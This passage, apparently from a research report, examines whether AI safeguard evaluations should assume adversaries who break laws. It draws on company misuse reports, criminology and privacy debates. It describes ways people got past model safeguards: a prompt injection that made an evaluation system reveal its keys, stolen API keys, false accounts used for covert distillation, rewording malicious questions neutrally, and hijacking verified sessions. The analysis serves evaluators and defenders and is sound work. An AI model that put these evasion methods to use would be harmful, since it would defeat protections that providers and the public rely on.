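| AI Security Institute | Developer's choice | Breaches of usage policies | Theft of the model |
| NIST | Motivation, skill, resources, time, numbers | Break-ins, insiders, jailbreaks, breaches of terms | How far to trust existing barriers |
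| European Commission | Ability to draw out capabilities; for thieves, people, months and money | Insider attacks, theft of weights | Whether to expect states |
| OpenAI | Novice or expert; small or well-resourced operation | Stolen identities, multiple accounts, repeated attempts | Biological scenarios confidential |
| RAND | People, time, money, infrastructure | Bribery, extortion, break-ins | Misuse through ordinary accounts |
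| Common Criteria | Time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity, equipment | Any, scored by difficulty | Risk of punishment |

### Exclusions that enter through scope

An evaluation that formally includes rule-breaking adversaries can still exclude them in practice, usually through a decision about scope, budget or working conditions that is not obviously related to the law.

Theft is the clearest case. The AI Security Institute leaves security against model theft out of its safeguard principles. This is sensible, because protecting a data centre takes different expertise from testing refusals, but it means a model can pass its safeguard evaluation even if its weights are easy to steal. The EU code covers safeguards and security in separate commitments, so a signatory has to address both. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already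 public, since stealing it would give a thief little uplift over what they could download.

Other exclusions concern particular adversaries. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, its security standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to what such states could already do. This is a better reason for excluding them than the illegality of espionage. It also differs from the reason nuclear security rules exclude enemy states, which is probably that the armed forces deal with them. But it covers only a state's own use of the model. A state could pass the weights to a group that does need the help, or lose them to another thief. An insider with no interest in weapons could sell them.

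Limits on attempts are harder to notice. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around refusals on cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran without the additional filters that OpenAI uses in its products. This refusal rate measures single attempts, but a real attacker can try again. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

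The evaluator still has to choose $n$, and the right choice depends on which rules the adversary breaks. Suppose a provider bans an account after $k$ failed attempts, the adversary has $m$ accounts, and each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{km}.$$

An evaluator who limits attempts to the number one account can make before it is banned assumes that the adversary will accept the ban. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success and an account is banned after 20 attempts. An adversary with one account would succeed about 18% of the time, and one with 20 accounts would succeed about 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Attempts that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, which makes extra accounts less useful, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

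OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and examines more of those users' activity. A tester who attacks from one account all week may end up facing this stricter version. A criminal who starts each day with a new account, or with a stranger's account in good standing, would be more likely to face the ordinary version. If testers with one account each report only the final refusal rate, the safeguards will look stronger than they are against such a criminal.

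Testing only through the public interface can hide weaknesses too. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help with evading screening, every version with full production safeguards refused them. When OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers that check for dangerous biology, an early version of the model rarely refused, though earlier models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Outsiders with ordinary accounts would have seen only refusals and would not have known that the early version's refusals depended on the classifiers. NIST recommends considering every level of access an adversary might have, from a limited interface to the code and weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds.

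Testers also have deadlines. SecureBio received access on 26 October and new versions on 6 November, then delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It had 15 working days in total, and only the last week with the new versions. The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The outside attackers described in the same code have several months to steal a model, and a misuser with an account can continue for as long as the model is on sale. Short tests favour methods that work quickly, legal or not. Recruiting an employee or waiting for a useful password to leak could take longer than the whole evaluation.

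Testing safely also rules out some attack methods. According to OpenAI, the security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities in isolated environments with no public internet access. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Hugging Face incident shows why testers need isolation, but isolation also meant that the exercise contained no leaked passwords from the open internet and no real employees to deceive. The result on hardened targets is therefore stronger evidence about attacks on the technology than about intruders who log in with somebody else's details.

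Legal protection for testers can have a similar effect. Under the EU code, signatories give independent evaluators free access to their models after release and promise not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing their findings. The promise depends on conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or accessing users' confidential data in breach of EU law. These conditions are reasonable, but someone misusing a model won't follow them. If a method depends on reading another customer's conversations, evaluators who want to keep their protection can't try it, and someone has to assess it another way.

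Assessors can also exclude adversary methods through their assumptions about barriers outside the model. NIST tells developers to take account of existing barriers to harm, such as limits on access to physical materials. Many of these barriers are partly legal. For example, a supplier may refuse to sell a dangerous substance to anyone without a licence. This stops a customer who needs that supplier, but not someone who steals the substance, forges the licence or finds a dishonest seller. An assessor who treats the licence requirement as making the material unobtainable is assuming that the adversary obeys the law at that step, even if the specification describes a terrorist.

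NIST's draft offers a partial remedy, recommending that developers compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor. Where the team falls short, developers can give it more access, divide a complex task into parts or make its work easier in other ways. They should account for any remaining gap when they interpret the results of a capability test. NIST also recommends recording each red team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, access and time. Also recording how many accounts the team had and which methods it was not allowed to use would expose most of the exclusions above.

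## What rules do people who misuse AI break, and does illegality deter them?

AI companies publish reports about people they have banned for misuse, which describe how real adversaries got access to the models. Five of the six cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case about data centres comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The third column lists only the rules that people broke to get access to the model. Several broke other rules while using it.

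| Who acted | Aim | Rules broken to reach the model | Was this necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking hacktivist | Steal and publish data about a political movement | Criminal law (stolen keys) | No, but it was cheaper and harder to trace |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Steal data for ransom; reach an unreleased Claude model | Criminal law (intrusion, stolen keys) | Only for the unreleased model, which they never reached |
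| Developer of a platform for virologists | Give scientists in blocked countries access to Claude | Terms of use (regional block, false accounts) | Yes |
| Alibaba | Copy Claude's reasoning into its own models | Terms of use; possibly fraud law (false accounts) | Yes |
| Staff of a Chinese technology company | Sway American opinion about data centres | Terms of use (regional block) | Yes for ChatGPT, though another model could have written the posts |
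| Chinese dating-app studio | Charge people to chat with fake matches | Terms of use (regional block, resold access) | Yes to get in, no to get answers |

Both companies refuse to serve some countries, including China, and block access from them. People get around the block by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, or by going through a reseller.

### Stolen access

A hacktivist working alone in the spring of 2026 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. They wrote a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for API keys, the codes a provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Their tools then rotated among the working keys, which mixed their requests with those of the real owners. The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of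 them, including people's political opinions.

They could have paid for an account. The extortionist in the second row already had their own keys, but switched to a victim's as soon as they had stolen some. A thief can sell a stolen key, or use it at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The free computing alone can be worth a lot. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss stolen accounts because legitimate ones are easy to get.

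The extortionist got the keys from an AI company's automated evaluation system, using malicious instructions that made it reveal its credentials. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Their stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Because the model was not on sale, they had to break the law to reach it. They tried more than a dozen ways, and all of them failed.

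Criminals also use lawful methods when those methods make money. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

### Buying access from someone else

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer sent traffic through the United States and used false accounts and unofficial resellers. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists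 intended harm, and they may have broken only Anthropic's terms of use.

However, criminals increasingly supply some of these resellers with keys and login sessions stolen from legitimate customers. A scientist who would never steal an account can therefore end up using a stolen one, perhaps without knowing it. An evaluator who excludes stolen accounts because they assume the scientist is law-abiding would miss this route.

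The largest users of false accounts were companies. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is a normal technique, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing it to Claude covertly and without permission. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, Alibaba's operators had nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider would almost certainly notice a single account having millions of exchanges a day, so copying on this scale depends on false accounts.

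Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 false accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, well within normal use. A test that gives the adversary one account and looks for suspicious volume would not detect such a scheme.

These cases also weaken an assumption that seemed safe in data-protection law, that established organisations obey prohibitions because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Alibaba has both, but it still broke a foreign company's terms, perhaps thinking it had little to lose because that company had already refused to serve China. The problem extends beyond China, as Google (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

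### When ordinary use was enough

Many of these people had to break a rule to get access but could then just ask for what they wanted. The dating-app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. The studio's fraud was advertising the matches as human, which no single conversation revealed.

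The staff who posted about data centres asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons blaming the centres for higher electricity bills. They posed as Americans and posted these from fake social media accounts, but most got little or no response. A Russian procurement manager had Claude find suppliers and draft requests for quotes to get round European export controls. Anthropic found such work hard to detect because each request was ordinary. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that fraud networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts and translation.

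Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) finds that malicious users mostly want what other users want, which is research and help with troubleshooting. An experiment at Cisco suggests they need little disguise to get it. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask during an attack. GPT-4 complied 68% of the time when they stated the malicious purpose, and 99% of the time when they asked for the same kind of help in neutral, detailed language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 64% to 93%. Both models are now old, but a neutral question still breaks no rule by its wording, and a company that refused all such questions would also turn away system administrators.

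So an evaluator who excludes illegal and prohibited methods may correctly judge what a model will tell a fraudster but misjudge whether the fraudster can get access to it. For the dating-app studio, an identity check might have mattered more than any improvement in refusals.

### Who is missing from the reports

All this evidence comes from companies describing people they caught. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. The study omits anyone who got past both, probably including the most careful account thieves, whose activity looks like the account owner's, and small-time fraudsters who use one account and ask unremarkable questions.

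The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic warns that its examples are notable and novel rather than typical. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses of copying, so it has an interest in publicising their conduct. Some misuse never reaches a provider. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects one group, allegedly linked to China, of running open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, where no AI company could see the prompts.

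The reports therefore can't be used to estimate what share of misusers break the law. They do establish that some misusers use stolen accounts, which is enough to reject a blanket assumption that adversaries won't. The EDPB, for example, would accept earlier breaches in comparable situations as evidence against its presumption that people obey the law. Estimating how likely adversaries are to use stolen accounts requires other evidence.

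### Punishment and the chance of getting caught

Criminologists have studied the effect of punishment for decades, mostly on offences such as burglary and robbery. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviews this research and concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people far more consistently than the severity of the sentence does. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) similarly finds, in the economics literature, that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal work, but that there is far less evidence that it responds to harsher penalties.

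A penalty probably deters only people who think they might receive it. The maximum penalty for using a stolen account is therefore a poor guide to whether an adversary will use one. An evaluator needs to know both how likely arrest is and how likely the adversary thinks it is, since the two may be quite different.

The likelihood of arrest for cybercrime appears to be low. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues (2018) estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* that American authorities made about three arrests for every thousand cybercrimes reported to them. This rough figure understates the risk to a persistent offender. If each theft carried an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, someone who committed 200 thefts would have about a 45% chance of being arrested. Someone who stole twenty accounts for a single fraud would have about a 6% chance, and the actual risk is probably lower because many victims never report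 the crime.

The hacktivist and the extortionist were also committing more serious crimes than stealing keys. Stealing one more key probably added very little to their potential punishment, and using it may even have lowered their overall risk by hiding who was responsible. In such cases the law could give an offender a reason to commit the additional crime. A virologist with a career to lose, however, might give up if the only way to reach a model were to steal a password personally.

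Warnings have a limited effect. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into and showed some of the intruders a legal warning. The warning did not make them leave immediately or reduce how often intrusions occurred, but it did shorten the intrusions. A line in a provider's terms of use is easier to ignore than a banner on the screen, so it is unlikely to have a larger effect.

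### Crime across borders

Most of the people in the six cases were probably outside the reach of American police. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and a government has little reason to prosecute people who work for it. One of the operations in Anthropic's report stole from Ukrainian and European governments, and Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Its operators spy on those targets as a job, and American law against computer intrusion mainly limits where they can travel.

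International cooperation can still deter other offenders. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic, in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. There was no similar effect in countries that enforced the convention but opted out of its international cooperation. Hui and colleagues also found signs that attackers moved to other targets, which would mean that attacks fell less worldwide than in the countries that enforced the convention.

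Police have had more success acting against markets than prosecuting individuals. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect. In December 2018 the FBI seized several of these sites and made arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. British police also bought search advertisements warning potential customers that the attacks were illegal. While the advertisements ran, attacks stopped growing in Britain but kept rising in the United States.

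The customers of those sites were often young and inexperienced, and some may not have realised they were committing a crime. Discounting unlawful methods is best supported for this group, but safety evaluations of catastrophic misuse are seldom about such people. For a state agency or a professional extortionist abroad, the evidence supports a discount close to zero, although the agency may avoid a method for other reasons, such as the risk of revealing its tools.

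### Bans and identity checks

AI companies have published little data on how well bans work, but several of their cases describe what happened after a ban. When Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts, its developer returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, also returned.

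In Clymer and colleagues' model of safeguards, a ban is a delay that makes some people give up. A delay of a few days is negligible for an organisation with a year-long project, but it may discourage an impatient amateur. We can't tell from the published cases how often banned users give up or return. Returns are overrepresented because there is nothing more to report when a user gives up, but companies also can't count the people who return without being recognised.

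In some cases, filters on a model's answers have had clearer effects than bans. Anthropic's biology filters confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical work and study planning. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up on copying the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable because Anthropic's safeguards kept spoiling the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. The filters worked on the models they covered, but they also sent people to other models. Switching is easy for people who already use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that many do.

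Older research on social media and email provides measurements. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought false Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, worked out how to recognise them, and helped Twitter disable 95% of the several million they found. The mass ban hurt the market badly, but sellers began to recover within two weeks. Immediately after the ban, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought didn't work on arrival, compared with 54% two weeks later.

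Identity checks can have a similar weakness. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) studied the sale of Google accounts that came with a verified phone number. Sellers learned to use free internet phone numbers, and prices fell by 30–40% until Google penalised the phone carriers that sellers abused most. The check's value to Google could be measured by how much it added to the price of an account, but Google had to keep working to preserve that value.

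Criminals are also attacking checks on AI accounts. Google saw one China-linked group try to use a script designed to register premium accounts automatically, solve the puzzles meant to exclude bots and pass the text-message check. Another group pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic now requires proof of identity from some users it suspects of reselling access or connecting from blocked countries, and bans those who fail. This could stop someone who signs up under an invented identity, but not someone who has stolen a real customer's account. The extortionist also got around identity checks on other online services. Victims visited a lookalike website and completed a genuine check, and the extortionist then took over the verified session.

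Underground prices could help evaluators measure how well these safeguards work, as they did for Twitter and Google. Google found that average prices for stolen AI credentials more than doubled in 2026, IT Brief reports. Stronger security may have made the credentials scarcer, but Google also found that demand had risen sharply, which would raise prices even if every safeguard had failed. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to track prices before and after a provider introduced a check, and compare them with prices for credentials from providers that changed nothing.

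### Whether adversaries adopt a tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that capability evaluations can't measure risk by themselves, because criminals may have little reason to use a model for something it can do. Risk also depends on how often adversaries use the model and how much harm they do with it. They list four things that encourage adoption: lower costs, the ability to attack many victims at once, ease of use for beginners, and a better chance of evading defences. To judge the harm, an evaluator considers who would use the model, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and how many more people could carry out an attack.

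Their main example is phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such messages well and cheaply, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden fall in phishing in March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. Writing the messages was apparently not what limited phishers. If so, an evaluation that tests only how well a model writes would miss the more important question of what else phishers need.

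Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the same reasoning to their own 100 questions. The three models they tested almost always complied and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They rated the risk as moderate because the help mostly sped up techniques that intruders already knew, and complete beginners still couldn't carry out an attack.

Under this approach, evaluators would look at whether criminals use an unlawful method, rather than presume that its illegality deters them. For stolen accounts, they would check whether criminals buy them, how much they pay and what they gain. Fear of punishment is not one of the four adoption factors, though it could count as a cost. The threat reports have since provided some evidence on adoption, which suggests that evaluations should include stolen accounts.

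One objection to relying on adoption, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will take up, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. This objection has since grown stronger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda described adoption for phishing as low in early 2025, but by September 2026 Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that every threat actor uses AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A developer that had based its safeguards on the earlier picture would have had less than two years to replace them.

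Whether misusers adopt a prohibited method also depends on the safeguards. Few people will buy stolen accounts while a free one gives them everything they need, so an evaluator who looks for cases then will find hardly any. Strict identity checks would give misusers a reason to start buying. To predict how well new checks will work, the evaluator has to include stolen accounts before there is much evidence that anyone uses them.

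## What is the case for leaving unlawful methods out, and does it hold?

Few people argue outright that a safety evaluation should ignore crime. The best reasons for ignoring it come from debates about related questions, such as whether developers should publish model weights and whether hospitals should share patient records. The people who gave these reasons might not apply them to stolen accounts or bribery.

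### An adversary who can do anything

An adversary without limits defeats every system, because he can bribe the whole staff or steal the servers. A test that every AI assistant fails can't help a developer choose between two designs. El Emam and Arbuckle, who specialise in removing identifying details from health data, similarly argue in *De-Identification* that a data holder who finds any risk unacceptable can never share any patient records. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, their fellow specialist Daniel Barth-Jones compares such protection to door locks and seatbelts, which people consider worthwhile although neither is perfect.

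This is a good reason to limit the adversary, but obedience to the law is the wrong limit. A law-abiding adversary with unlimited money could buy the company that makes the assistant. Limits on money, time and staff solve the problem directly, which is why RAND gives even its crime syndicate a maximum budget.

Excluding unlawful methods can also hide differences between systems. Suppose stolen accounts cost $10 each at one provider and $300 at another, which has much better login security. A fraudster needs twenty accounts and has $1,000 to spend. If the evaluator includes stolen accounts, the first provider fails because twenty accounts cost $200, and the second passes because they cost $6,000. If the evaluator excludes them, both providers may pass, and the second gets no credit for its better security.

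Some unlawful methods may work against every product on the market, even for an adversary with a modest budget. That finding won't help a customer choose between products, but a government needs it to decide whether the products should be sold at all.

### Criminals with other routes

Another argument is that people who are willing to break the law can usually get what they want without the system. Yakowitz (2011) uses it in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* to defend publishing anonymised research data, arguing that a published dataset gives criminals almost nothing. A skilled programmer who wanted somebody's secrets would hack that person's computer rather than search an anonymous dataset. Hackers had already broken into a database of 160,000 University of California students' health records, and had demanded $10 million for 8 million records from Virginia's prescription-monitoring programme.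 Criminals could buy software for such attacks, whereas matching anonymous records to people required an understanding of the statistics.

For AI, the usual version of this argument relies on *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the additional risk that models with published weights create, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They ask analysts to identify the threat, including the malicious actors and their resources, and then to establish the existing risk and defences. Analysts next look for evidence that the models add risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a model adds no marginal risk by merely repeating biological information from Wikipedia.

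Marginal risk is a sensible thing to measure, but an evaluator can't measure it while ignoring unlawful methods. Let $c_0$ be the cost of an adversary's cheapest route without the system and $c_1$ the cost of the cheapest equally good route that uses it. The system saves the adversary

$$\max(0,\;c_0-c_1).$$

In the earlier fraud example, suppose ready-made scam scripts cost $300. Twenty stolen accounts on the assistant cost $200, so the assistant saves the fraudster $100. An evaluator who excludes stolen accounts would set $c_1$ at $1,500, the price of opening extra accounts, and conclude that the assistant saves him nothing. An evaluator who claims that criminals have better options therefore has to find out what criminals pay both for those options and for using the assistant.

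A model can add a little or a lot of risk even when another route exists. Kapoor and colleagues looked at two kinds of misuse in detail. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but open models let people without much skill produce images of a specific person. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, found six incomplete, and concluded that the evidence was too limited to describe the marginal risk of open models well.

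Their February 2024 judgement about software flaws also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Astra's weights are not public, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An evaluator would have to redo the comparison for each generation of models.

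*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. Incident reports about fraud and hacking describe crimes, so an evaluator who uses them has already included unlawful methods in the baseline, and must also include them when estimating the risk from an adversary with a model. But most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

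An Illinois court case from the 2000s gives an example of testing what an intruder could do without the disputed data. A newspaper had asked the state for a table of cancer types, diagnosis dates and postcodes, to see whether some cancers clustered in particular places. The state refused, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney testified that she could name most of the patients with a rare childhood cancer. Yakowitz points out that Sweeney had found the likely patients in about $2,000 worth of other datasets and used the table only to check her answers, so someone who wanted to harass patients could have done so without it. The table's value to an intruder remained disputable, however, because Sweeney called it the "gold standard" for confirming her matches.

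### When the other route is a competitor's model

AI companies have since extended the argument to each other's products. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that such rules appeal because a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

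Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold. Many of the people AI companies have banned were indeed using several models, sometimes because one helped with requests that another refused.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers each accept 5% more risk than the one before, the last accepts 63% more than the starting level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI's study of its open-weight model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, recommends considering absolute as well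 as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level.

The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* rejects the use of marginal risk altogether. Its example is a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, which would be unacceptable even if other laboratories were careless too. This is a fair criticism of relying on marginal risk alone, but rejecting the measure entirely goes too far, since a developer needs to know what difference its model makes.

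### Leaving crime to the police

Police already investigate theft, banks block suspicious payments and companies employ security staff. An AI developer has no police powers and may be bad at police work. Kapoor and colleagues support part of this argument when they tell analysts to account for existing defences. Email filters, for instance, can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

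They also warn that existing defences may be inadequate, and give the example of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which could overwhelm the police. The low arrest rate for cybercrime suggests that police were struggling with it well before AI models could help criminals much. An evaluator should therefore credit a defence with its measured effect. If a bank's records show that it stops 90% of fraudulent payments, the evaluator can use that figure.

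Measuring each defence separately is still not enough, because one unlawful method can weaken several of them at once. Suppose a provider's identity check, its misuse filter and the victim's bank each independently stop 90% of ordinary fraud attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. If the fraudster steals an established customer's account, he has already passed the identity check, and the filter, which is more lenient with trusted customers, stops only half of his attempts. The bank still stops 90% of the rest, so one attempt in 20 succeeds, fifty times as many as before. This problem could go undiscovered if the identity team leaves account thieves to the filter and the filter team leaves them to the bank.

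Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem when discussing legal liability. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that its own failure to protect him made no difference, because exposure at the others would have killed him anyway. Some courts would hold all five liable. Similarly, a developer can't show that its safeguards are adequate by pointing to other organisations that might stop the same criminal, especially if those organisations are counting on the developer.

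### The burden on lawful users

If developers prepare for the worst criminals, their safeguards may also burden other people, such as a biology student whose questions are refused or a customer who can't open an account without a passport. Similarly, Cavoukian and Castro (2014) argue in *Setting the Record Straight* that exaggerated fears of re-identification discourage organisations from sharing data that could benefit the public.

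Organisations can also use privacy as an excuse to keep their data secret, and assuming an adversary who will use any method, lawful or not, would make that excuse easier. Yakowitz describes how the University of California, Los Angeles refused to give admissions data to a professor on its own admissions committee, citing "serious privacy concerns". The professor had openly questioned whether the university was using applicants' race improperly. The university gave similar data to another professor under a restricted licence.

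These burdens on lawful users matter when a developer decides which protections to adopt. They don't justify leaving a method out of a test, because testing whether stolen accounts work doesn't burden lawful users. The test might even spare them some trouble. If it shows that most serious misusers would use stolen accounts, the developer may prevent more misuse by alerting customers to unusual logins than by refusing more biology questions.

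The argument is stronger in data-protection law, where including one more criminal method may turn anonymous data into personal data and impose duties on everyone who holds it. An AI company can create the same difficulty with a rule that requires certain safeguards after a certain test result. Evaluators may then feel pressure to assume a weaker adversary to avoid triggering expensive safeguards. Changing the rule would be more honest. If a company thinks a 2% success rate for account thieves is acceptable, it can set the limit there and let others criticise it.

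### The quarrel over de-identification

The paper by Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, and Castro, a think-tank analyst, started an argument that closely resembles the one about adversaries in AI evaluations. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Felten, replied in *No silver bullet* (2014) that estimates of re-identification risk were low because they assumed "artificially constrained" adversaries. Cavoukian and Castro had mostly considered large-scale attacks that used free public data to identify people. They had paid little attention to a spouse, nosy neighbour or investigator with some private knowledge, or to a data broker with a large database of its own.

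Most of those people do not need to break any law, so an evaluator can make an adversary unrealistically weak even without excluding crimes. The dispute over Sweeney's earlier work is an example. She had identified the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, from his sex, birth date and postcode. Cavoukian and Castro objected that such a method fails if somebody else shares those details. Narayanan and Felten answered that a real attacker would carry on, for example by checking which record mentioned a condition with visible symptoms. Sweeney had stopped because she had already made her point.

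The two sides also estimated the risk differently. A team led by El Emam prepared a set of insurance claims for the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million prediction contest, and estimated the chance of identifying a patient at 0.84%. The organisers asked Narayanan to attack the data, and he calculated that an adversary might identify up to 12.5% of patients. About a quarter of the patients had at least seven diagnosis codes, and an adversary who knew seven of a patient's codes could single out roughly half of that group.

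El Emam and Arbuckle thought this adversary implausible, since most patients don't know many of their own codes. They added that anyone who already knew so much would learn little from the data, and that Narayanan had not identified a single real patient. Both percentages are correct on their own assumptions, so the dispute is about what the adversary knows, which depends partly on whether the adversary breaks the law. A neighbour is unlikely to know seven diagnosis codes, but a clerk who copies an insurer's files could know them for thousands of people. El Emam and Arbuckle's point about learning little still has some force, because the clerk would already have much of what the contest data contained.

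For a guarantee that doesn't depend on guesses about the adversary's knowledge, Narayanan and Felten recommend *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. The organisation adds random noise to its results, using a procedure $M$. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results $S$, the procedure must satisfy

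$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but usually requires more noise. Suppose an adversary has stolen every other patient's record and thinks the remaining patient has a 10% chance of having HIV. After seeing results published with $\varepsilon=0.1$, he can raise his estimate to at most about 10.9%. With $\varepsilon=5$, he might raise it to about 94%. The adversary may have any amount of computing power and outside information, yet the test still distinguishes strong protection from weak. This is a good answer to the claim that a worst-case adversary makes every system look the same.

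But the guarantee covers only what the organisation publishes. Someone who bribes a database administrator gets the original records, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ prevents that. AI developers also have no equivalent guarantee for a model's refusals, so they have to choose an adversary to test against.

Cavoukian and Castro's side was right that demonstrations don't measure how often attacks happen. El Emam and Arbuckle cite a review that found 14 known attacks, of which only two involved data de-identified to existing standards, and both had very low success rates. Yakowitz knew of no case in which anyone had re-identified people to exploit or humiliate them, and called the adversary in the computer-science literature "a mythical creature". Barth-Jones (2015) criticises researchers on the other side for failing to specify the motives, steps and information that a successful attack would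 need.

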